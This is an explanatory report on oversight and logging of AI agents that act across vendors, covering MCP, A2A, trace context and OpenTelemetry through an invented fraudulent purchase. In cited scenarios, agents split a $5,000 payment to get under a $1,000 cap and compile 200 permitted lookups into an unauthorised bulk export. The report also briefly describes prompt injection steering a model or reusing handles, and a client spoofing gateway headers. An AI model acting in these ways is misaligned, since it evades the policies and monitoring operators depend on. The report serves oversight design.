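# Oversight of AI agents whose actions cross several vendors and platforms

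## Who sees what when one agent uses many vendors

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Oversight means people can follow what an agent does, step in when something goes wrong, and work out afterwards what happened and who is responsible. A company that runs the model, the tools and the agent on its own machines can do most of this from its own logs, but capable agents seldom run entirely within one company. An agent that pays an invoice may use a model from one company, an email service from a second and a payment service from a third. Each company logs only its own part of the work, so no single log records everything the agent did.

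### The parties to one task

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and starts again. A program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The framework counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. That definition let the company study agents one tool call at a time. The loop matters more here because the hard cases run over many calls.

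A trajectory is the full sequence of model calls, tool calls, messages and effects by which an agent carries out one task. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the model calls, tool calls, tool results and harness decisions behind one user request. That is enough for engineers who want to serve agents quickly, but oversight also has to cover effects, such as money leaving an account, because those are what people complain about.

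The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the accounts it uses. The model vendor hosts the model and receives the agent's model calls. A tool server is a service that offers an agent functions such as search, email or payment. An affected party is anyone the agent's actions affect, and may never have dealt with the operator or the vendor before. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same roles and adds an "authority", such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, with standing to ask a vendor to search its logs.

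A single task can involve many companies, partly because of cost and partly because companies specialise. Chocron and colleagues note that an operator that calls a vendor's model avoids the expense of hosting one and gets immediate access to the strongest models. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) identify five kinds of party around a single cloud-hosted agent: the cloud operator, the model provider, the agent provider (who adds prompts or fine-tuning), the tool providers and the user. Even their example of a compliance application, in which two agents share the work, needs an outside model, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. Common connectors make such combinations easier to build. The main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent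 discover another and give it tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, lists "accountability fragmentation" among the patterns it considers unlikely to resolve on their own.

Agents that use an outside model and outside tools are everyday products, but agents that deal with another company's agent are much rarer. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that organisations seldom deliberately connect agents to one another. Their closest example of agents dealing with each other in purchasing is Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

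### A purchase in twelve steps

This invented example extends the Walmart case by giving the supplier an agent too. An employee of a manufacturing firm tells the firm's purchasing agent to reorder forty valves on the terms in the supplier's last email and to pay the deposit.

1. The purchasing agent receives the request.
2. It calls model vendor A, whose model writes a request for the supplier's email.
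3. It sends that request to a hosted email tool.
4. The email tool queries the mailbox provider and fetches the message.
5. The agent calls vendor A again, with the text of the message, and the model drafts an order.
6. The agent sends the order as a task to the supplier's agent.
7. The supplier's agent calls model vendor B.
8. The supplier's agent queries the supplier's own stock database.
9. The supplier's agent replies that the valves are in stock, and gives bank details that somebody has altered.
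10. The purchasing agent calls vendor A with this reply, and the model writes a payment request.
11. The agent orders the payment from a payment provider.
12. The payment provider instructs a bank, and the money goes to a fraudster.

Business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to redirect a payment, cost victims a reported $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud, according to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. That figure does not measure how often agents fall for this fraud.

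If every company keeps perfect logs, each has a direct record of the steps in which its own system sent or received the message. The twelve steps divide as follows under that rule.

| Party | Steps it records directly | Steps out of 12 | What its own systems do not record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm (operator) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 | 8 | The mailbox query, the supplier's internal work, the instruction to the bank |
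| Model vendor A | 2, 5, 10 | 3 | Whether any tool call ran |
| Email tool | 3, 4 | 2 | Why the firm wanted the message |
| Supplier | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 | The employee's request and the payment |
| Model vendor B | 7 | 1 | What the supplier's agent finally sent |
| Payment provider | 11, 12 | 2 | Where the bank details came from |

The mailbox provider and the bank would each hold one step as well, 4 and 12.

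A full account of the twelve steps needs records from at least four parties. Only the firm has a record of step 1. Step 4 is recorded only by the email tool and the mailbox provider, step 8 only by the supplier, and step 12 only by the payment provider and the bank. No company has records of more than one of these four steps, so no three companies can cover them all. The firm, the email tool, the supplier and the payment provider together have records of all twelve steps.

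The firm can see eight of the twelve steps, but its log shows only that the wrong account number arrived at step 9, not how it came to be wrong. An intruder may have changed it in the supplier's systems, or a document that the supplier's agent read may have contained planted instructions that steered vendor B's model, an attack known as prompt injection. The supplier's records bear on both possibilities, though the supplier also has the most reason to present them favorably. Vendor B sees only one step, but its records may provide the best check. If the text B received already contained the wrong number, the tampering happened before step 7. If B's model received the right number and wrote the wrong one, the error occurred in that call. If the model received and wrote the right number, someone changed it later.

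The exact numbers depend on which company runs which part. If vendor A also ran the email tool, A would also see steps 3 and 4. If each party rented its servers from a different cloud provider, several more companies would have something to log, though the example leaves them out.

### Direct and second-hand records

Vendor A has a direct record of three steps, but it holds text about eight. The employee's request reaches A inside the first model call. A's model writes the request for the email at step 2, and the message comes back to A at step 5. The order to the supplier, the supplier's reply and the payment request pass through A's model in the same way. Vendor A therefore has text about steps 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, which its own systems did not record directly. These records are second-hand, meaning that each is one party's copy of what another party reported.

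Whether a model vendor can see a tool call being carried out depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool use with Claude* separates server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's own machines, from client tools, which run in the customer's application. With a client tool, the model writes a request, and the customer's code carries it out and sends back a result. The vendor sees the request and the reported result, but not whether the code ran the request as written, ran something else, or made the result up. Chocron and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator can also paraphrase or remove incoming information before the vendor receives it.

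A model vendor knows least about what happens after its last call in a chain. In the example, vendor A's model writes the payment request at step 10 and the agent does not call A again, so A never learns whether the firm paid. Anthropic reports the same problem in its study of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, saying it cannot determine whether the financial trades its model orders are real or simulated. It also has no reliable way to link a customer's independent requests into one session, so a vendor in A's position might log steps 2, 5 and 10 as three unrelated calls. Anthropic can, however, follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it built the harness as well as the model.

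The same limit applies at the other end of the chain. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) give the example of a company's agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees an authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own systems, but not what the employee originally asked for, what limits the company had set, or whether some tool along the way changed the task. The company can offer its log, but then the provider has to judge the company's account by evidence the company controls. The payment provider in the purchasing example is in this position at step 11. The order is genuine and comes from a real customer, but the customer's log is the only evidence of what the customer meant.

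This is why some designers want each party to record only what it observed. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour. The service's record would show the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. An investigator could then compare the service's record with the agent's, and a mismatch would itself be evidence.

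Direct records also have gaps. An agent's log usually has one entry per action, and an action can be "run this script". *AgentSpy* (2026), a proposal for observing agents at the level of the operating system, points out that such a log does not show what the script did, such as which files it read. Some model providers also encrypt the model reasoning they return, so the operator's log shows the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. The firm's log has one entry for each of the eight steps, and its harness determines how much each entry covers.

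### Watching live, reconstructing afterwards, attributing

People want these records for different purposes, and a log that serves one may be useless for another.

Live oversight is meant to stop harm before it is done. It requires only a small part of the trajectory, but that part must be available immediately. In the example, the firm could have caught the fraud between steps 9 and 11 by comparing the account number in the reply with the one it already had on file. Other companies' records would not have helped. After step 12, the firm's position is much worse because no firm can reverse on its own a commitment that has crossed into another organisation. Reid and colleagues observe that the remaining options are cooperation, contractual disputes and the courts, which all move at human speed, slower than the agents. They add that the people responsible for live oversight must be able to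 interpret what they see. A feed of every message from both agents would not meet this condition if it moved too fast for anyone to read.

An investigator reconstructing events afterwards has more time but needs far more material. The four-party minimum matters here, and investigators will often fall short of it because companies delete logs on different schedules and some will refuse to hand them over. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as a normal feature of agent deployment, to be planned for from the start. Even the logs that survive may be hard to match. The email tool's entry for step 4 needs a link to this purchase, such as an identifier carried over from step 3, to distinguish it from the many other mailbox queries made that hour. Reid and colleagues call the failure to join records across an organisational boundary a "broken attribution chain".

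*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a rule that is useful when only some of the records are available. The auditor must be able to tell missing evidence from evidence that nothing happened. If the payment provider can produce a complete log for the afternoon and it shows no second payment, then no second payment went through that provider. If the provider has no log for the afternoon, nobody knows whether there was a second payment. Both cases look the same in a merged timeline unless somebody has marked the gap.

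Attribution means linking an observed action to the account or organisation behind the agent that took it. (Reid and colleagues use the word more broadly, for working out whose action caused an outcome.) Attribution can succeed with almost no reconstruction. For example, the payment provider can correctly attribute step 11 to the firm within seconds because the agent used the firm's credentials, but this doesn't help anyone find the fraudster.

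If the supplier's agent had instead been an impostor from the start, the firm would have the impostor's messages and perhaps a network address, while Vendor B would have the account that paid for its model calls. But the firm would not know that B was the vendor, and B would have no reason to look. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The affected side sees only outward behaviour, the vendor sees only model calls and accounts, and neither can link the two alone. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where attribution came only once two companies' separate investigations came together. They accept that ordinary investigation, with subpoenas and financial records, can solve single cases, but doubt that it can keep up with the number of incidents agents will produce. This is a forecast, though a reasonable one.

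Finding the account does not establish who is to blame either, because the operator behind it may be a criminal, a careless business, or a business whose agent someone else hijacked. To tell these apart, an investigator must again reconstruct what happened.

### Harm from steps that are each permitted

Sound permission checks at each company do not guarantee that the whole process is sound. The email tool can check that the agent may read the mailbox, and the payment provider can check that the firm may pay. But in the purchasing example, a permission check at any of the twelve steps would have passed, because the employee was entitled to order valves, the supplier's agent was entitled to send bank details, and the firm's agent had authority to pay.

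Harm can also arise without a criminal. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a support agent that has permission to open individual customer records. The agent retrieves 200 records through separate authorised queries and compiles them into a single database. The result is a bulk export, which no individual user has authority to make, and a check on single requests cannot detect it.

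The owner of the customer database can count 200 lookups, but a busy support desk may make that many in a morning. The lookups become an export when the agent compiles the records into a file, which happens in the operator's software. If the agent used its model to compile the file, the model vendor also has the records, but they may be scattered over calls that the vendor cannot link. If the 200 records came from four outside services, fifty from each, no service could count more than fifty lookups, and only the operator could see all 200.

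Forrester gives a second example, involving payments. Company policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent that needs to pay $5,000 sends five transfers of $1,000. A single payment provider could add them up if someone had set it up to do so, but if the transfers were split among five providers, each would see only its own.

The operator can also miss problems that its own records would reveal. Writing for the accounting firm PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a scenario in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* in which one company runs agents on four business platforms, from Salesforce, Oracle, Workday and SAP. One agent closes sales, another books the revenue, another updates commissions, and another buys the services needed to fulfil the contract. Every access review passes for nine months. Then an internal audit finds 87 deals on which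 the company paid more in commission than it earned, because commissions went up before the costs of fulfilment were visible. The records on all four platforms were correct, and the company, as a customer of all four, could have combined them at any time, but it did so only through a manual analysis of margins.

These are constructed cases from firms that sell advice, and they don't show how often such things happen. But the mechanism is real enough. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a live agent disclosed more than its user had agreed to in over a third of runs, even though every step was authorised. A guard that kept a running total stopped this.

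An operator that built its own agent can keep a running total in the harness, which all the calls pass through. Many operators buy their agents from someone else, though, and Forrester warns that a bought agent may not expose its plan, actions or trajectory. In that case, the operator cannot check the sequence of actions against its policy, and the supplier, which may be able to see the sequence, has never read that policy.

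## What the agent protocols record and what they leave out

What each company can log depends heavily on the message formats it shares with the others. In the purchasing example, MCP could carry the agent's requests to the email tool and the payment provider, and A2A could carry the order to the supplier's agent. Both specifications are public, so anyone can check which message fields are required, optional, or absent.

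### One tool call, field by field

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Its maintainers had planned another for December, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November gives 30 March 2027 as the new target.

Suppose the email tool is an MCP server with a function named `search_mail`. At step 3, the client, the part of the firm's software that connects to tool servers, sends the server a web request. The request has headers, which are short labelled lines at the top, and a body, which holds the content. The main fields are listed below.

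| Field | Value in the example | Must the client send it? | What the email company can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` (header) | 2026-07-28 | Yes | Which version of the rules applies |
| `Mcp-Method` (header) | `tools/call` | Yes | The client wants to run a tool |
| `Mcp-Name` (header) | `search_mail` | Yes, for a tool call | Which tool |
| `Authorization` (header) | An access token | Only if the server demands one | Which account is asking |
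| `id` (body) | 1 | Yes | Which reply belongs to which request |
| `arguments` (body) | The supplier's name and a date | As the tool defines | What to search for |
| `clientCapabilities` (body, metadata) | Empty | Yes | Which optional features the client supports |
| `clientInfo` (body, metadata) | purchasing-agent, 1.0 | No, but recommended | The name and version the client gives for itself |
| `traceparent` (body, metadata) | A trace identifier | No | Which wider trace the call belongs to |

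The arguments are the most informative part because they contain the search itself, but no field records the reason for it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the protocol's reserved metadata keys, which cover versions, software names, capabilities, progress reports, subscriptions, logging and tracing. None records the employee's request, the model that wrote the call, or any limit the firm had set. The firm could add its own keys, but the email company would have no duty to read or keep them.

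The sender fills in the `clientInfo` field and nobody checks it. The specification advises against using it for security decisions. The field also names a program rather than the company running it, and thousands of companies may run the same program. The access token is much better evidence because the server can verify it, but MCP only recommends its authorisation framework, and some servers run without any authorisation.

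The `id` field is also not much use for matching logs, because it only has to differ from the sender's other requests that are still waiting for a reply. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, Alexander (2026) notes that the official TypeScript and Python kits number requests by counting upwards separately for each client object. A busy email service will therefore receive many requests numbered 1.

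One action can also take several requests. If the payment provider wants confirmation before it sends the deposit, its server ends the first request with a result marked `input_required`, and the client sends the whole call again with the answer attached. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server that needs to link the two attempts has to put its own identifier in text that the client returns. Because the answer comes from the client's software, the provider's log records an approval from the firm but doesn't show whether a person gave it.

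A similar problem arises when the connection drops before the reply arrives, because the client has to resend the request under a new `id`. Unless the payment tool requires an order number or something similar, its log may not show whether the second request was a retry or a second payment.

### What a gateway can read

The method and tool name appear in both the body and the headers. The maintainers added the header copies for gateways, programs that sit between agents and tool servers and forward, limit or block requests. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer no more than ten database queries a minute. A gateway used to have to parse the body of every message to enforce this limit, and in most cases Körbächer had seen, nobody wrote such rules. The gateway can now enforce the limit by counting headers.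 Encryption hides both headers and bodies from outsiders on the network, so the benefit goes to whichever party runs the gateway.

A gateway that reads only the standard headers can tell that an agent called a payment tool, but not how much it paid or to whom. The Model Context Protocol transport rules let the tool server mark arguments for the client to copy into extra headers. The marked arguments can be text, whole numbers or true/false values, but not decimal numbers. A payment provider that wanted to expose amounts would have to express them as text or as whole numbers, for instance in cents.

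In Forrester's example of a payment split among five providers, the operator could run a gateway in front of all five and add up the transfers. Unless every provider chose to expose the amount in headers, though, the operator would have to read the message bodies.

A client could try to get past the gateway by putting a harmless tool name in the header and a different one in the body. Servers that read the body must reject such a mismatch, but only under the new version. Under older versions, nobody compares the header with the body, so the rules advise gateways to reject such requests. Körbächer tells platform teams to add that check immediately. He also warns that clients encode any value with unusual characters, so a rule about "São Paulo" will silently fail unless the gateway decodes the header first.

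### Calls without a session

Until July, a client using the Model Context Protocol began with a handshake. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then attached to every later request. The new version removes both the handshake and the identifier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gives reliability and scale as the reasons. Any machine in a large service can now answer any request without access to a shared memory of earlier ones. Servers also must not assume that two requests belong to the same conversation because they share a connection.

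Tool companies have therefore lost the protocol's one built-in way of grouping calls. According to *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by two MCP maintainers, Hugging Face had earlier run its MCP service without sessions and could not track which clients were making which calls. It then began to use session identifiers for its analytics. Under the July rules, a client that follows the recommendation gives its name with every request. This restores part of that information but does not show which calls belonged to one task.

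The old session identifier did not reliably show which tool calls belonged to the same conversation. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A session in a tool company's log could therefore be one search or a whole day of unrelated conversations, and the company could not tell which.

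Alexander also cites an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% had no application code that referred to the session identifier and only 2.5% stored application data under it. The survey is good evidence that few programs would break, but weaker evidence about record-keeping, because it did not separately count servers that used the identifier only to label their logs.

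For those servers, Alexander suggests labelling logs with the authenticated account or with a correlation identifier on each request. The account is too broad a label, because the firm's purchasing agent may place all its orders from the same one. A correlation identifier could single out one order, and MCP reserves metadata keys for OpenTelemetry trace identifiers, but clients do not have to send them.

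Servers that need to remember something between calls now use what Alexander calls explicit handles. For example, a shop's tool creates a basket and returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes when it later adds an item or checks out. Unlike the earlier session identifiers, which two programs exchanged without showing them to the model, a handle appears in the model's text, so the model vendor, the operator and the tool server may all log the same string. An investigator could use that string to match their records, although the maintainers did not introduce handles for that purpose.

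Relying on handles would work only for some tasks. A mailbox search creates nothing lasting, so it needs no handle. A handle also identifies an object, such as a basket, rather than a task. Several agents can fill the same basket, and a user can reopen it in another conversation a week later. The protocol doesn't mark the string as a handle, so the investigator would have to recognise it. Körbächer points out that because the model can read the handle, a prompt injection may be able to read and reuse it too. He recommends that servers check on every call whether the account is entitled to use the handle.

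### Logs and permissions

MCP has its own logging feature, which lets a tool server send messages about its work to the client over the same connection as the result. The July version deprecates this feature. The reasons given in the Model Context Protocol proposal were that mature alternatives already existed and that the feature added more complexity than it was worth. The recommended replacements are standard error for local tools and OpenTelemetry for structured records. The old feature still works, and Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for its removal.

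This is probably an improvement for engineers, but the old feature had an advantage when the tool belonged to another company, because it sent the tool server's messages to the customer. The firm could receive the email company's account of a search together with the search results. OpenTelemetry records go wherever the person who configures them chooses, which for a hosted tool will normally be the tool company's own monitoring system. A customer who wants a copy has to negotiate for one. The loss is limited, since servers always decided what to put in these messages and the proposal describes adoption of the old feature as low.

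The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have put more work into permissions. Normally each employee approves each tool server separately. With the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, the employer's sign-in system (its identity provider) controls which servers each employee may reach. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reported that the extension is now stable and that users sign in once instead of answering a consent prompt for every server. The protocol's page on the extension recommends it to organisations that need "an auditable authorization trail for all MCP server access".

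Such a trail records what an agent was allowed to access, but not what it did. In the purchasing example, it would show that the employee's agent had permission to use the payment provider's server that day, but the entry would be the same whether the agent had paid the supplier, the fraudster or nobody. The identity provider helps to grant the permission, but the tool calls then go from the client to the server without passing through the identity provider. The firm's identity provider also covers only that employer, so it has no record of what the supplier's agent was allowed to do.

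An investigator can use the trail to rule out any employee who never had access, and an administrator who suspects that an agent has been hijacked can withdraw its access to many servers from one console. But installing the extension does not give a company an audit log of its agents.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol know about the gap in audit trails. Their March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails first among the problems that enterprises run into, and placed those problems in a priority area that it described as the least defined of four. The August roadmap says that enterprise work in the cycle just finished had focused heavily on security.

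### Agents that keep their work to themselves

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the project joined the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts MCP.

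The A2A specification describes an exchange between a client and a remote agent. In the example, the supplier publishes an agent card, a file that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. The firm's agent reads the card and sends a message, one turn in the conversation. The supplier's agent may then open a task, a unit of work with a unique identifier and a status such as completed, failed or rejected. It returns any output, such as a confirmed order with bank details, as an artifact.

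The task identifier is better for matching logs later than anything MCP requires. Both companies hold it, it lasts for the whole job, and the firm can use it afterwards to request the task's status and message history. But the supplier's server may return fewer messages than the firm asks for, and it may answer simple requests with a plain message without opening a task. The firm can also ask the supplier's agent to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee that this will work.

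Each message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent". The firm's agent writes under "user", as a human buyer would, so the supplier cannot tell from the role in its log whether a person or a program placed the order.

Between receiving the message and returning the artifact, the supplier's agent calls model vendor B and queries the stock database. By design, A2A does not show the firm either step. One of the protocol's guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents work together without having to share their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

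The principle has an engineering reason and a commercial one. If the firm's agent needed to understand how the supplier's agent planned its work, the two companies would have to use compatible software, and every new supplier would require another integration project. A2A's main purpose is to avoid that. The commercial reason is secrecy. A supplier would be unlikely to connect its agent to customers if they could read its prompts, its margins and the names of its own suppliers. The Agentic AI Foundation says that the more than 150 organisations behind A2A include direct competitors, and they would probably not have agreed on a protocol that exposed this information.

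Opacity also gives third parties some protection, since an agent's working notes may contain other customers' data. A protocol that required full disclosure would probably have few users.

These missing records make it harder to explain a bad result, such as the altered account number at step 9. The firm may not know how many companies took part. If the supplier's agent had passed the order to a third company's agent, the firm's A2A records could look the same, and an investigator might not know to ask that company for its logs.

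The principle allows agents to keep their internal work private but does not require it. The firm can still demand the supplier's records in a contract, but it cannot assume that the protocol will provide them.

### The traceability extension

A2A also allows optional extensions. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google's engineers that makes part of an agent's work visible. An agent that supports it returns a log of its steps, each of which is a call to a tool or to another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its log can be included in the first agent's log, and so on down the chain.

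In the example, the firm's trace could include an entry for the supplier's agent, containing a query to the stock database and perhaps a lookup of the bank details. That would give the firm's investigators a place to start. But the supplier's agent would be reporting its own actions, and an intruder who controlled it could leave out the lookup that mattered, so the investigators would also want the database's own log.

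If the supplier's agent lacks the extension, the firm's trace shows the call to the supplier but nothing the supplier's agent did in response. If the supplier supports the extension but a subcontractor does not, the trace stops at the call to the subcontractor. A company with something to hide can therefore end the trace by not supporting the extension.

An entry with nothing inside it can also mean that an agent supports tracing but called no tools. The agent card helps distinguish the two cases because agents list their extensions there. An investigator would need the card as it stood on the day of the purchase, so the firm has a reason to save a copy with the order.

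The firm can read the card in advance and refuse to deal with agents that do not offer tracing. An agent can also require clients to support an extension, and the A2A library documented on pkg.go.dev has a specific error for a client that has not declared that support. Neither company can make the other switch tracing on, so whether it is used depends on which of them needs the business more.

The word "traceability" on a card does not guarantee that the customer will receive a trace with the answer, either. Another vendor, aion, publishes an extension with the same name that passes trace identifiers forward with each request but tells servers not to return any trace information in their answers. Each company keeps its own records, which somebody has to combine later. This suits companies that want to keep their steps private. Every extension has a unique identifying web address, so a buyer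 who cares about tracing should check the address rather than the name.

### Required, recommended and optional

The protocols recommend or make optional much of the information that would help an investigator. An MCP client can follow every compulsory rule without sending its software name or a trace identifier, and it can also omit a token if the server does not ask for authorisation. If all three are missing, the server's log would show that some program ran `search_mail` with certain arguments at a certain time. An A2A agent can also comply fully while returning only its answer.

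A specification cannot show how many companies go further than this. Default settings probably have more influence than the text, and they do not favour fuller records. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the official TypeScript kit, explains that software built with the new kit keeps using the older protocol until a developer opts in to the July version. Even then, the client requests log messages from servers only if the developer adds the setting, and servers are not allowed to send them without a request.

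Adoption figures do not show what agents record in practice. The MCP release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main development kits, but download counts do not show which fields the finished programs send. The Agentic AI Foundation lists Huawei and Tencent among the companies using A2A but does not say whether their agents return a trace.

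## How telemetry standards link records, and where the link breaks

Software engineers faced a version of this problem before agents existed. One click on a shopping site can set off calls to dozens of programs, and when the page loads slowly, engineers have to find out which program was slow. They do this with distributed tracing. Each program records what it did and labels the record with a shared identifier, so a search for the identifier finds all the records for that click. The trace keys that MCP reserves in its metadata come from this practice.

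Telemetry consists of machine-readable records that software emits about its own operation. The basic record in tracing is a span, which covers one operation, such as a database query, and has a start and end time. A trace is the tree of spans for one request. Building that tree requires each program to pass identifiers, known as the trace context, to the next.

### One identifier through the whole purchase

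The common format for these identifiers is *Trace Context* (2021), from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards. When one program calls another, it adds a `traceparent` header to its request. The header's value has four parts separated by hyphens, as in `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`.

| Part | Value | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | 1 byte | Which version of the format applies |
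| Trace identifier | `4bf9…4736` | 16 bytes | Which trace the request belongs to |
| Parent identifier | `00f0…02b7` | 8 bytes | The caller's own span for this request |
| Flags | `01` | 1 byte | Whether the caller may have recorded its span |

Each byte takes two characters, and the whole value is 55 characters long. The receiving program creates a span with a new identifier and records the caller's span as its parent. When it calls another program, it keeps the trace identifier and puts its own span's identifier in the parent field.

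Suppose every company in the purchasing example did this. The firm's software generates a random trace identifier when the employee's request arrives, and every span in the table below carries that identifier. The span identifiers are invented and shortened to four characters, and the first two characters of each one show the step.

| Operation | Who records the span | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
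| Handle the employee's request | The firm | `01a0` | None |
| Send the email search | The firm | `03a0` | `01a0` |
| Run the email search | Email tool | `03b0` | `03a0` |
| Query the mailbox | Email tool | `04a0` | `03b0` |
| Send the order | The firm | `06a0` | `01a0` |
| Handle the order | Supplier | `06b0` | `06a0` |
| Call model vendor B | Supplier | `07a0` | `06b0` |
| Query the stock database | Supplier | `08a0` | `06b0` |
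| Order the payment | The firm | `11a0` | `01a0` |
| Handle the payment | Payment provider | `11b0` | `11a0` |
| Instruct the bank | Payment provider | `12a0` | `11b0` |

The three calls to model vendor A would add three more spans under `01a0`. The supplier's reply at step 9 has no span of its own because it is the answer to the order.

An investigator who had all these spans could start at the instruction to the bank and follow the parent identifiers up to the employee's request. The investigator could also use the trace identifier to distinguish this purchase's mailbox query from all the others. But the header does not carry the spans, which each company sends to its own monitoring system. Somebody has to collect them before they form a tree.

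### Tracestate and baggage

A second header, `tracestate`, lets tracing products pass along identifiers in their own formats. W3C illustrates it with two invented products, Congo and Rojo. A program traced by Congo sends `congo=t61rcWkgMzE`. The next program uses Rojo, which adds its own entry in front and leaves Congo's unchanged, so that Congo can find its last position if the request returns to a program it traces.

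The `tracestate` list can hold 32 entries, but only one per tracing product. If a request passes through the same product twice, the second entry replaces the first, so an investigator can't read the list as a record of the route. The entries also name tracing products, which many companies may share.

Baggage, a third header, carries any facts a developer wants to send with a request. The firm could put its purchase order number there, and the payment provider could store the number with the payment. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed the baggage format as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage before a finished standard, with completion expected in the second quarter of 2026.

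### Trace context inside MCP messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also connect programs on one computer through standard input and output streams, which have no headers to carry trace context. Some developers were already putting the trace context in the metadata of MCP messages before proposal SEP-414, now final, added this practice to the protocol's documentation.

The proposal reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. MCP metadata keys normally have a prefix based on a web domain, but the proposal exempts these three because developers might otherwise pick different names. If the firm's client wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and the email tool looked for `traceparent`, the tool would find nothing and the trace would break.

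Reserving names for trace values does not ensure that software uses them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby kit passes the three values to the server unchanged but does not depend on any tracing software, so the developer has to connect them to a tracing system. For the Python kit, Kludex (2026), who also sponsored SEP-414, proposed a change that adds the trace context to outgoing requests and creates spans on both sides. Even with that change, the kit keeps no spans until the user configures somewhere to send them. An email tool could therefore receive a valid `traceparent` without recording anything.

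### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

An investigator also has to understand what each span describes. OpenTelemetry, an open standard and toolset for producing and exporting telemetry, publishes "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for operations and their details. The project's working group on generative AI started in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) by Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry. The group first covered model calls and later added agents and MCP.

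The conventions give each span a kind. A client span is the caller's record of a call to another program, a server span is the receiver's record of the same call, and an internal span covers work within one program.

| Span | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | A call to a model | Client |
| `invoke_agent` | Giving an agent a task | Client if the agent runs elsewhere, internal if it runs in the same process |
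| `execute_tool` | Running a tool | Internal |
| `tools/call` | Calling a tool through MCP | Client for the agent, server for the tool |

The firm's trace would have an internal `invoke_agent` span for its own purchasing agent. The `chat` spans for vendor A, the `tools/call` spans for email and payment, and a client `invoke_agent` span for the supplier's agent would sit below it. If both sides pass on the trace context, the email tool's server span sits directly under the firm's client span.

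In Greptime's worked example of a complete trace, the MCP call has a server span beneath it, but the model calls have no spans beneath them. Such a trace contains the customer's description of each model call but none of the model vendor's records. The customer can still ask the vendor about a particular call by citing `gen_ai.response.id`, the unique identifier of the model's answer, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording. If the vendor also keeps that identifier, it can find the call without any trace context.

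Spans carry further details as named attributes, including the agent's name, identifier and version, the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and the reason the model stopped. A conversation identifier can link several requests, though the conventions require it only when the software has one.

The attribute `gen_ai.provider.name` may not name the company that ran the model. Many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's API may record `openai` for a call that went to another company. OpenTelemetry suggests using the server address and the model names to identify the real system.

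### Prompts and outputs are off by default

A trace recorded with default settings would show that the purchasing agent called the payment tool, how long the call took and whether it succeeded, but not the account number. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the default leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. Someone has to turn on content recording, which in VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, means changing the `captureContent` setting.

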